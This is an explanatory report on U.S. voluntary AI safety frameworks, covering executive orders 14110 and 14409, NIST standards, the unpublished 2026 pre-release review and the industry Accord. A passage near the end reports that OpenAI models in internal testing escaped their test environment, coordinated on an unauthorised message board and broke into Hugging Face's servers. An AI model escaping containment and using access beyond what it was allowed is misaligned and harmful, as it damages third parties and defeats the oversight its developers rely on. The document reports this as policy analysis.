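# Voluntary AI safety frameworks in the United States: how executive orders produce them and what makes companies comply

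## What an executive order can and cannot require of AI companies

Voluntary AI safety frameworks are sets of practices or procedures that no law specifically requires AI companies to adopt. They are the U.S. federal government's main means of overseeing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, as the law firm Lathrop GPM noted in June 2026, and no federal statute requires a developer to test a frontier model or show it to the government before release. The frameworks come from the executive branch, and some start with an executive order, a written directive from the president to federal agencies that a later president can revoke.

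### Where an order gets its force

The US Constitution does not mention executive orders, and no statute gives presidents a general power to issue them. Presidents have issued them anyway since George Washington, and courts accept the practice. An order has the force of law only if it rests on a power that the Constitution gives the president or that Congress has delegated, according to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a report for the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress on law and policy.

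That condition is easy to meet inside the government, because the president heads the executive branch and can tell the secretary of Commerce to write guidelines. To bind a private company, the president needs a more specific power. Richards notes that few orders on domestic matters rest on constitutional powers alone, and most use a power granted by statute. In April 2020, for example, President Donald Trump used the Defense Production Act to have the secretary of Agriculture keep meat and poultry plants running during the pandemic. The 1950 law lets presidents direct industry for national defence.

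The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills so that a strike would not stop production. The Supreme Court held the order unconstitutional because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorised the seizure. Courts still use the scale from Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority, and at its "lowest ebb" when the president acts against the will of Congress. Jackson put Truman in the last category because Congress had already created methods of seizure that Truman had not used.

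If no statute authorised it, an order requiring AI developers to obtain a licence for each new model would fall, at best, in Jackson's uncertain middle category. A developer challenging the order would probably sue the agency rather than the president, because the Supreme Court has held that courts cannot directly review a president's own acts under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies act. Courts can, however, set aside an agency's action to carry out an order if that action conflicts with the governing statute.

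### Executive Order 14110 and its reporting duty

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, is the clearest case of such borrowing in AI. Most of the order assigned tasks to agencies, but in section 4.2 Biden told the secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models", which are broadly trained models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Bloomberg Law expected the duty to reach OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, among others (*Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight*, 2023).

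The power to compel answers came from the Defense Production Act, which allows the president to obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. A 2012 order had already delegated that power to the Commerce Department, which had delegated it to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), as BIS explained in the Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal. The law therefore required companies to answer BIS's questions, and the Act makes wilful refusal a crime.

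Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. It also applied to owners of large computing clusters, defined as machines in one data centre with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, such a cluster would need about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations.

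Developers had to tell the department:

- what training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), and how they guarded them;
- how the model had performed in red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and what the company had done about the results.

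Until NIST, the government's standards agency, wrote guidance on these tests, companies had to include in the third item any results on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, on influencing real or virtual events, and on a model's ability to copy itself. Cluster owners had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

Section 4.2 required companies only to disclose information. It did not oblige them to reach a given score or to hold back a model that did badly. The Congressional Research Service, in *The AI Executive Order and Its Potential Implications for DOD* (2023), judged that Biden had most likely relied on Title VII of the Act, which lets the government compel information. A president cannot turn that power into one to license products by citing it in an order.

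BIS sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to the companies it had identified. In September 2024 it proposed requiring companies to report each quarter any training run or cluster above the threshold that they planned for the next six months. Companies would then have 30 days to answer BIS's follow-up questions, and BIS would keep the answers confidential. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time. All or virtually all models then in use fell below the threshold for models, so the duty was aimed at the next generation of systems.

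The use of the Defense Production Act drew objections. The Congressional Research Service quoted a commentator who called it a "surprising move", because presidents typically use the Act in national emergencies, and critics in Congress asked what notices about AI systems had to do with defence production. BIS replied in effect that makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already used AI models, so the government needed to know which American models were in development, how reliable they were and how well their developers protected them. This reasoning better justifies collecting information about models the armed forces might buy than about a model's ability to copy itself, which BIS linked to defence by citing the danger that foreign adversaries would use the models.

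Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, and needed no vote in Congress to do so. The order is one of 78 entries in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), and Trump gave no reason specific to AI for revoking it. He also told White House officials to review what agencies had done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend those actions as appropriate.

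The Defense Production Act remained in force after the order ended, and Trump was still reassigning powers under it among agencies in September 2026, in the White House's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026). As long as the Act stays in force, a later president could have the Commerce Department send AI companies much the same questions again.

Trump's own order on frontier models, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, invokes no comparable power. He told agencies to design a review that developers may join before they release a model. Section 3(c), in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), bars agencies from reading the section as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), pointed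 out that Trump did not specify what happens to a company that declines, which gives agencies room to develop incentives.

An agency can also act against a company without a new executive order if it has a statutory power or asserts one. Ten days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic, the developer of Claude, a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use the company's Mythos and Fable models. The department cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the export regulations. Anthropic could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. The law firm Mayer Brown questioned the legal basis in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), because the department's Bureau of Industry and Security had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software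 is not an export. A customer sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority.

### The agencies involved

Five federal bodies recur in the frameworks of 2023 to 2026.

- The **National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)** is a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards and guidance but does not regulate AI.
- The **Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)** is the part of NIST that tests frontier models, and until 2025 its name was the US AI Safety Institute.
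- The **National Security Agency (NSA)** is the military's signals-intelligence agency, and its director decides under Executive Order 14409 which models have strong enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models".
- The **Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)**, in the Department of Homeland Security, issues binding security directives to civilian federal agencies and helps operators of critical infrastructure such as hospitals and utilities.
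- The **Office of the National Cyber Director** is the White House office that coordinates cybersecurity policy across the government.

None of them can fine a developer for releasing an unsafe model.

### Four instruments

Documents called "frameworks", "agreements" and "commitments" differ considerably in who backs them and what a company risks by ignoring them, but news reports often use the three words interchangeably.

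| Instrument | Who signs | Who can check | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | No company; the agency publishes it | The company itself, or an auditor or customer it lets in | Nothing, unless a contract or regulation adopts the guidance |
| Agreement between one company and an agency | The company and the agency | The agency, as far as the terms give it access | Whatever the terms provide; otherwise the cooperation may end |
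| Joint public pledge | Company leaders, usually at the White House | The public, from what companies disclose; outside auditors if the pledge provides for them | Criticism, but no penalty made for the purpose |
| Statute | Legislators pass it and the president or a governor signs it; companies sign nothing | The agency that the statute names, and the courts | The penalties in the statute, such as fines or court orders |

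The best-known guidance is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, which any organisation may use or ignore. But voluntary guidance can become mandatory. Biden's Executive Order 14110 told agencies to incorporate the framework into security guidelines for critical infrastructure, and then to take steps towards making suitable parts of those guidelines mandatory. Writing about the 2026 review, Arnold & Porter similarly warned developers that voluntary standards may later appear in regulations or as conditions of government contracts.

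Agreements with individual companies let the government examine models more closely. NIST's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic provided for access to major new models before and after public release. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that they did not cover every frontier developer or provide for the public to see the testing. Outsiders therefore have to trust that the agency is diligent. The review under Executive Order 14409 had the same weakness in early September 2026, when its terms were still not public.

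In a joint pledge, the promises are public, but the evidence that companies keep them mostly stays inside the companies. Two examples are the promises that AI companies made to the Biden White House from July 2023 (the 2023 commitments) and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord), which six companies signed in September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the Accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is a little harsh, because the signatories also accepted independent audits, according to the Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The Accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), though the White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according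 to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

Only a statute can both bind companies without their agreement and stay in force under a new president without renewal. In mid-2026 there were only proposals at the federal level. The Congressional Research Service listed a House bill that would require evaluation of certain models before deployment, and a discussion draft on transparency and security testing for frontier models. Several states have already passed AI laws. Lathrop GPM advised clients that Colorado's and California's remain enforceable until courts rule or Congress acts, even though Trump called in December 2025 for federal law to override state law (preemption).

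### Timeline, January 2023 to December 2026

- **26 January 2023:** NIST publishes its AI Risk Management Framework.
- **21 July 2023:** Seven companies make the first of the 2023 commitments. Eight more, including Nvidia and IBM, join in September, according to a White House fact sheet stored by Longterm Wiki.
- **30 October 2023:** Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- **26 January 2024:** BIS sends AI developers its mandatory survey.
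- **August 2024:** NIST announces testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.
- **11 September 2024:** BIS proposes quarterly reporting.
- **20 January 2025:** Trump revokes Executive Order 14110. Three days later he signs an order promoting American leadership in AI.
- **June 2025:** The Commerce Department renames the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI.
- **11 December 2025:** Trump orders the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.
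- **21 May 2026:** Trump withdraws a draft order that reportedly would have asked developers for up to 90 days of access before release.
- **2 June 2026:** Trump signs Executive Order 14409, with a window of up to 30 days.
- **12 June 2026:** Commerce sends its export-control letter to Anthropic. The government lifts the restrictions on 30 June, as Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported.
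- **9 September 2026:** Advocacy groups ask Trump to publish the review framework, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).
- **29 September 2026:** Six companies sign the Accord.
- **October 2026:** Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force that follows up the Accord.
- **3 December 2026:** The White House says the six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reports in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor".

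## How federal agencies write a voluntary standard in public

NIST writes most of its guidance through an open process that can take a year or more. The president or Congress tells the agency to produce a document, NIST asks the public what should go into it, and anyone may attend the workshops and comment on the drafts. NIST has a practical reason to consult the companies it hopes will use a framework, because they are free to ignore it if they think it is bad.

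### The Cybersecurity Framework

The best-documented example is the Cybersecurity Framework, a guide to managing the risk of attacks on computer systems. President Barack Obama ordered it in Executive Order 13636 on 12 February 2013, a few months after a cybersecurity bill had failed in the Senate. The order was meant to protect critical infrastructure such as power grids, banks and water systems, most of which private companies run. It gave NIST one year to produce the framework. NIST's *History and Creation of the CSF 1.1* lists the order's design criteria, including that the framework be cost-effective, be neutral between technologies and include guidance for measuring how well organisations carried it out.

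Two weeks later NIST published a request for information, a formal set of questions to the public, in the Federal Register. It asked which security standards companies already used and how well they worked. By 8 April NIST had received more than 270 responses. According to its *Initial Analysis of Cybersecurity Framework RFI Responses*, they came from individuals, large corporations and trade associations, and some were only a few sentences long. NIST based the agenda for its next workshop on these responses.

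NIST held five workshops between April and November 2013. The first was an online broadcast from the Commerce Department, and universities in Pittsburgh, San Diego, the Dallas area and Raleigh hosted the others. In Pittsburgh, participants spent three days in parallel sessions telling NIST staff what worked, where they needed more guidance and which topics the framework should avoid.

NIST expanded the text between workshops, releasing an annotated outline on 1 July, nine days before the San Diego meeting, and a full draft on 28 August. Participants in Dallas asked NIST to explain more clearly how the main parts fitted together and to phrase its recommendations as outcomes. NIST opened a 45-day comment period on 29 October, which drew more than 200 comments. It published version 1.0 on 12 February 2014, exactly a year after Obama signed the order. NIST counts more than 3,000 workshop attendees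 and 15,000 comments in all. The comment total presumably includes individual points within submissions and remarks at workshops, since the two formal calls brought in only about 500 documents.

Version 1.0 has three parts:

- The **core** is a list of 98 outcomes in 22 categories, grouped under five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. One outcome, for instance, is that the organisation has an inventory of its physical devices. Beside each outcome NIST cites the passages of existing standards that explain how to achieve it.
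- A **profile** is an organisation's own selection from the core. A company writes one profile for the outcomes it achieves now and another for those it wants to achieve, and the gap between them becomes its work plan.
- The **tiers**, from 1 ("partial") to 4 ("adaptive"), describe how thoroughly an organisation manages cyber risk.

NIST started asking users about their experience in August 2014, six months after publishing the framework. It began a formal revision in December 2015 with another request for information, which drew 105 responses. Two drafts followed in 2017. According to version 1.1, the first draft drew more than 120 comments and the second more than 85, and about 1,200 people attended workshops. NIST released version 1.1 in April 2018, after 28 months of work. The revision took more than twice as long as the original, probably in part because no president had set a deadline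 for it. Version 2.0, released in 2024, added a sixth function, "govern".

### Who uses the Cybersecurity Framework

Obama's order was aimed at private operators, but the framework became mandatory only for federal agencies. In Executive Order 13800 of May 2017, Trump required the head of every federal agency to use it to manage the agency's cyber risk and to submit a risk report within 90 days.

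The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises agencies' spending and management, could collect data on agencies' cybersecurity because it had its own metrics and agencies had to report. It assessed the reports with the Department of Homeland Security, and its *Federal Cybersecurity Risk Determination Report and Action Plan* (2018) found that 71 of 96 agencies had cybersecurity programs that were "at risk" or "at high risk". This is weak evidence about whether the framework works, because the agencies had only just been required to adopt it.

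There is much less data on private companies. The research firm Gartner estimated that 30% of US organisations used the framework in 2015 and projected 50% by 2020. "Use" can mean anything from reading the framework's core to rebuilding a security program around it, so even an accurate estimate would not measure how much companies changed.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, examined the framework's use in critical infrastructure in *Agencies Need to Assess Adoption of Cybersecurity Guidance* (2022). Eight years after the framework was published, the lead federal agencies had determined the extent of its adoption in only three of 16 sectors. They had taken first steps in four more and none in the other nine. Obama had asked for guidance on measuring performance, but the framework fell short on this. Officials had told GAO two years earlier that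 they lacked precise measures of improvement and that the framework's voluntary nature made it hard to collect data.

### The AI Risk Management Framework

The AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023 comes from a statute, not an executive order. In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress told NIST to develop "a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy [AI] systems" (quoted in Mondaq's *NIST Seeks Feedback on Draft AI Risk Management Framework*). A president can therefore have NIST rewrite the framework, but removing the duty to have one would take another act of Congress. Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 in 2025 did not change the framework's legal basis.

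NIST followed much the same steps as in 2013. It published a request for information in July 2021 and later extended the deadline to 15 September. A concept paper, two drafts and three workshops followed. The work took 18 months, and more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government contributed, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

The framework has four functions. **Govern** means deciding who in the organisation is responsible for AI risk and under what rules. **Map** means working out what a system is for, who will use it, whom it affects and what could go wrong. **Measure** means testing for those risks, and **manage** means deciding what to do about them, including whether to release the system. Govern applies across the organisation, and a company can apply the other three to one system at a time.

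Take a company that is weeks away from releasing a model that writes software. In mapping the risks, its staff have concluded that the most serious one is that criminals will use the model to break into other people's systems. Under "measure", the company would then do roughly the following:

1. It chooses a metric for that risk, such as the share of known software flaws that the model can exploit without human help. It also writes down which risks it has no good way to measure.
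2. It brings in people who did not build the model, either its own experts or outsiders, to run or check the tests.
3. It tests the model under realistic conditions, with the same tools and internet access that customers will have, and documents the test set so that someone else could repeat the work.
4. It compares the result with the level of risk it has decided to accept.
5. After release it tracks incidents and user reports, and checks whether the tests predicted them.

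NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) has a section on risk tolerance but leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept. If the model exploits 40% of the flaws, one company could release it while a competitor holds back an equally capable one, and both could truthfully say that they follow the framework.

Companion guides add detail without changing the main text. The Playbook suggests actions under each heading. NIST accepts comments on it at any time and incorporates them twice a year. "Crosswalks" match the framework's parts to those of other standards, and "profiles" adapt the framework to a particular technology or industry.

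### Standards from private bodies

NIST leaves some standards to outside bodies, as federal policy encourages. Under the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, agencies must use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless that would be illegal or impractical. These are mostly private organisations in which companies, experts and public officials agree on a text. Under OMB Circular A-119, which explains how agencies should apply the policy, such a body should be open and balanced between interests, follow due process and hear appeals. Consensus here means general agreement after the members have considered objections, so one company cannot veto a standard.

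The policy saves agencies from duplicating work, and it lets companies build to one standard for several countries. It also shifts influence towards organisations that can afford to send experts to committee meetings for years. Some standards bodies charge for their standards, while NIST's are free to download.

The main such committee in AI belongs to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for a company's system for managing AI, and auditors can certify that a company meets them. A certificate shows that the company has and follows procedures, but it doesn't show that a given model is below any particular level of danger.

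NIST has also tried to speed these bodies up by writing "zero drafts" with public input and offering them to a standards body as a starting point. One is on AI testing. NIST invited comments on its outline until September 2025 and aims to fit the text to current and future ISO/IEC standards. In a keynote for a summit of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), Schlenoff noted that as of February 2026 there were still no consensus standards for AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

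### What survived the end of Executive Order 14110

By May 2024, NIST had four drafts under Biden's order open for comment, according to the Federal Register: a profile of its AI framework for generative AI, a guide to secure software development, a plan for international work on standards and a report on labelling synthetic content. NIST issued three of them in final form on 26 July 2024, according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024), and the fourth later that year. The 270 days that Biden had allowed ended on 26 July.

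NIST still listed the generative AI profile in 2026, after the order had ended. Once published, the profile did not depend on the order, because it is voluntary guidance that supplements a framework required by statute.

AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the document most relevant to frontier models, fared worse. It offers developers voluntary practices for reducing the risk that people deliberately use their models to cause harm. NIST published a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025, days before Trump revoked the order. Comments on the second draft were due by 15 March. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* gave its status as "processing consultation" in December 2025, and NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) still listed it as a second public draft in March 2026. The timing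 suggests that the change of government stalled it, although NIST has not given a reason.

The new administration's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the AI Risk Management Framework. One likely candidate for removal is the 2023 text's recommendation that teams with diverse backgrounds and expertise inform decisions about AI risk. The plan also gave NIST and CAISI new work. A March 2026 presentation by NIST (2026) lists evaluating Chinese frontier models for alignment with Communist Party talking points, developing standards for high-security data centres, and producing guidelines to help federal agencies run their own evaluations. In April 2026, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page still described the framework as under revision.

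More than 240 organisations had helped write the framework in public over 18 months, but the White House could still order parts of it deleted with a one-sentence instruction.

### What NIST and CAISI published in 2026

Most of the new documents cover how to test AI systems and respond when something goes wrong. After Trump's order of 29 September 2026 on "super intelligence", NIST began replacing "AI" with "SI" in its publications, and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

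- **January:** CAISI released a draft guide to testing language models with automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a computer can score. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says the draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. A separate report, NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, deals with the statistics of such tests.
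- **April:** Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, outlined a profile of the framework for operators of critical infrastructure.
- **July:** NIST started a program that grades models on data reserved for the purpose, as Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported. Developers cannot train a model to do well on questions that they have never seen.
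- **August:** NIST proposed the "TEVV-Athlon", a four-stage method by which organisations design their own tests from a set of events and tools. It is meant to replace one-size-fits-all testing, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).
- **October:** NIST, CISA and the NSA issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of highly capable agents. They are meant especially for models that developers have not yet deployed or that have reduced safeguards, as gHale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, explained.
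- **November:** NIST published findings from a May workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) names clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users as one area for future work. A draft classification of attacks on AI systems followed a week later.
- **24 November:** CAISI released a draft on measuring "uplift", meaning how much better people do at a task with a model's help than without it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments until 22 February 2027.

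The uplift draft may be the most useful of these for frontier safety. Much of the worry about biological and cyber misuse is that a model might give attackers abilities they would otherwise lack, and a benchmark score alone is not enough to determine whether it does.

### What openness buys and what it costs

Public drafting brings in knowledge that an agency's staff do not have. The complaints at the Dallas workshop in 2013 came from people who would have to use the Cybersecurity Framework, and they came while NIST could still change it. In March 2026, Princeton researchers sent CAISI their findings on how reliably AI agents perform because they bore directly on the benchmark guide (Princeton University, *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, 2026). CAISI did not have to know about this work in advance or pay for it.

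Openness also lets outsiders see who asked for what, if the agency publishes the comments. NIST published them for the AI Risk Management Framework. CAISI said it did not plan to publish the feedback on the benchmark guide, though the feedback could still be disclosed. The White House was far less open than CAISI with the pre-release review framework, which it finished in August 2026 but did not publish, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

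The case that openness increases adoption is plausible but weaker. Companies that helped to write a framework know it and have fewer reasons to object to it, and some state laws now reward companies that follow NIST's. But NIST drafted the Cybersecurity Framework about as openly as any, and Gartner estimated that 70% of organisations were not using it a year after publication. There is no similar framework drafted in secret to compare it with. In *NIST Rolls Out AI Risk Management Framework*, Desmond found that people who work with AI in business and government first reacted to the AI framework with a mix of acceptance and scepticism. NIST's website gives examples of organisations that use it, but these cannot show how many others do not.

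Writing a standard in public takes a long time. NIST began work on the AI framework 16 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and finished it eight weeks after. The profile for generative AI, which most readers by then wanted help with, took another 18 months. The comment period on the uplift draft alone is 90 days, three times the longest period of pre-release access under Executive Order 14409. Deadlines help, and NIST met both Obama's and Biden's to the day, but a deadline in an executive order lasts only as long as the order does.

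NIST's frameworks contain few numbers, so for the most part an auditor cannot check a company against them. If one could, a slower framework might be worth the wait. But there are good reasons to avoid numbers. A single limit would not suit both a hospital's scheduling software and a frontier model, and hundreds of organisations with different interests will agree on "assess the risk" long before they agree on how much risk is too much. Numbers also become outdated quickly, and Biden's computing threshold for reporting was a rough guide to danger even when it was new.

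Without a limit, though, an auditor can confirm only that a company ran tests, recorded the results and followed its own rules, so a company with lax rules passes as easily as one with strict rules. The 2026 drafts on benchmarks and uplift address part of this problem. If developers measured the same thing in the same way, outsiders could compare their results, and a customer, an insurer or a legislature could choose the limit that NIST has not set.

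## The 2026 framework for government review before release

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 is the basis for the main federal review of frontier models before release. Trump gave a group of agencies 60 days to design the review, far less time than NIST usually takes. The White House showed the finished framework to selected companies but did not publish it. Outsiders know about the review from the order, press accounts of an August briefing and a lawsuit over the records.

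### Why Trump signed the order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and withheld it from the public because of safety concerns. By early May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched its capabilities, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). According to a legal summary on Mondaq, Mythos and another OpenAI model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, prompted the order. Until then the administration had consistently resisted proposals that might slow AI development.

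A software supplier can use this ability to find a flaw in its code and then issue a patch, but a criminal can use it to find the same flaw and break in. If both get the model on the same day, the criminal probably benefits first, because one successful attack is enough, while the supplier has to write the patch and get its customers to install it. Much of the order is meant to give defenders a head start.

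In section 2, Trump told agencies to strengthen the defences of federal computer systems. He also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse within 30 days to help AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure coordinate how they find flaws and distribute patches. The White House announced the clearinghouse, named GOLD EAGLE, on 14 July, 12 days late. It did not identify the participating companies or their terms, according to the *Complaint* (2026) that the non-profit Protect Democracy filed to open its lawsuit for the records. In section 4, Trump told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Section 3 covers the review of new models.

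### One model's path through section 3

Suppose a company has almost finished a model, and its own tests suggest it is very good at breaking into computer systems. The company plans to give the model to a few large customers on 1 April and release it to everyone some weeks later.

The process starts only if a developer contacts the government. Under section 3(b), developers "would be able to" ask whether a model they are developing is a covered frontier model. The agencies get no power to demand a model from a developer that does not ask.

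The government then tests the model with a classified benchmarking process that measures "advanced cyber capabilities". The Treasury, the NSA and CISA share responsibility for developing the benchmark. Public tests of this kind often give a model vulnerable software and check whether it can find the flaw and write a working attack. The classified benchmark may do something similar.

The agencies may not have enough staff for this. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, noted that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. CAISI already tests models under separate agreements with developers, but the order gives it no role, as Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) pointed out. The agencies must consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST, so they could still draw on CAISI's experience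 indirectly.

The agencies compare the result with a threshold, and a model that reaches it should count as a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science and technology adviser, the director of CISA and, as appropriate, other defence officials. That phrase, from the Federal Register, could refer to setting the threshold, classifying an individual model, or both. The same office would presumably do both in practice, but a company disputing its classification would want to know who made the decision.

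The designation lets the company choose whether to give the government use of the model for up to 30 days before it goes to "other trusted partners", but creates no duty. In this example, the government could have the model from 2 March. The order also provides for requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. A developer has good reason to want them because the model's weights may be its most valuable asset.

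The order's window of up to 30 days ends when the first outside partners receive the model, although press reports often describe it as the 30 days before public release. Trump set no limit on the time between partner access and general release, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days. He also set no minimum length for the window, so a company that gave the government one day would still comply with the order. An earlier draft had reportedly asked for up to 90 days.

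Before 1 April, the company and the government would also choose the trusted partners together. The stated aims are "secure innovation" and stronger cybersecurity for critical infrastructure. In section 2, Trump mentioned rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might need access to covered models. But the order contains no criteria for selecting partners, no limit on their number and no procedure for applying. The order also has no rule for deciding who prevails if, for example, the company wants to include a bank and the officials object.

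The partners would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems, and the company would then release it to everyone. Under Section 3(c), none of this can be read to authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that courts would have quickly blocked an attempt to impose such a requirement without a statute.

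### What the order leaves open

The order sets a threshold for which models are covered but no criteria for passing the review. If the testers find in the second week that the example model can disable a type of controller used in water plants, section 3 does not direct them to ask for a fix, require the company to make one, or extend the 30-day window while it does. When the 30 days are over, the company may release the model as planned.

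Trump also attached no consequence to declining the review. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, nevertheless calls the arrangement voluntary in name only. Its main evidence is the Commerce Department's export-control letter to Anthropic. The letter is evidence of what the government can do to a developer by other means, but it does not show that officials have punished any company for declining the review.

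Companies that take part have little legal protection. Section 5(c), a standard clause in executive orders, prevents anyone from using the order to enforce a right against the government. A developer whose model leaked from a government computer would need another legal basis for a claim, such as a contract. Any terms companies have agreed with the government are not public.

The benchmark in section 3(a) covers only cyber capability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold. Biden's reporting duty also covered biological weapons. The narrow scope makes testing easier. Testers can check whether a cyberattack worked, and the NSA knows more about this than almost anyone, whereas realistic tests of help with biological weapons are slower and more dangerous.

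A capability test also reveals little about what a model will do without instructions. In July 2026, OpenAI models in internal testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. About 1,200 AI agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board, and some 700 took part in the attack, according to an independent investigation cited by Protect Democracy. A benchmark could have shown that the models were capable of such an attack, but it probably would not have predicted that they would carry one out.

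The review's timing leaves another gap. At least one of the models in the Hugging Face incident was unreleased, and the harm happened while its developer was still testing it. A review that starts a month before outside partners get a model would have come too late to prevent the harm.

### From the order to an unpublished document

The 60 days ended on 1 August. Fortune (2026) reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft and sent in edits in late July. On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been complete by the deadline. The official would not tell reporters what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*.

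The next day, White House staff went through the document with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies", according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Officials told the companies that the White House would not publish the framework. They also said they would hold a public event later in August to promote it, people familiar with the meeting told the news site Semafor.

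The most detailed account of the framework is Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relies on several people briefed on the meetings. They said the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source system (one whose developer keeps the weights private) with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and "national security risks", but does not clearly define either term. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and officials from several parts of the administration would take part.

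If this account is right, the framework differs from the order in two ways. Trump's order does not distinguish between open and closed models, and it ties the designation to cyber capability, while the "national security risks" in this account could include biological weapons or much else. Without the framework's text, outsiders cannot tell whether the agencies widened the test or only described it loosely to companies.

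Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. The government then tests roughly what customers will get, so its results are less likely to be out of date at release. But a company that has already announced a launch date, bought computing power and briefed customers will be less willing to make large changes than it would have been earlier.

The sources also said that employees would have limited access to a model during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, took this to include the developer's own staff. This restriction may be the most demanding term in the framework, because companies use unreleased models in their own work. Critics of earlier proposals had called such internal use a blind spot. But the restriction would help only during the review, and staff may have been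 using earlier versions for months by then.

*SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026), an article in the conservative Daily Signal, reports that some people in the industry thought the briefing gave them little guidance, while others said this was because the framework would change with the technology. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed things outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers and whether companies may share models with foreign governments.

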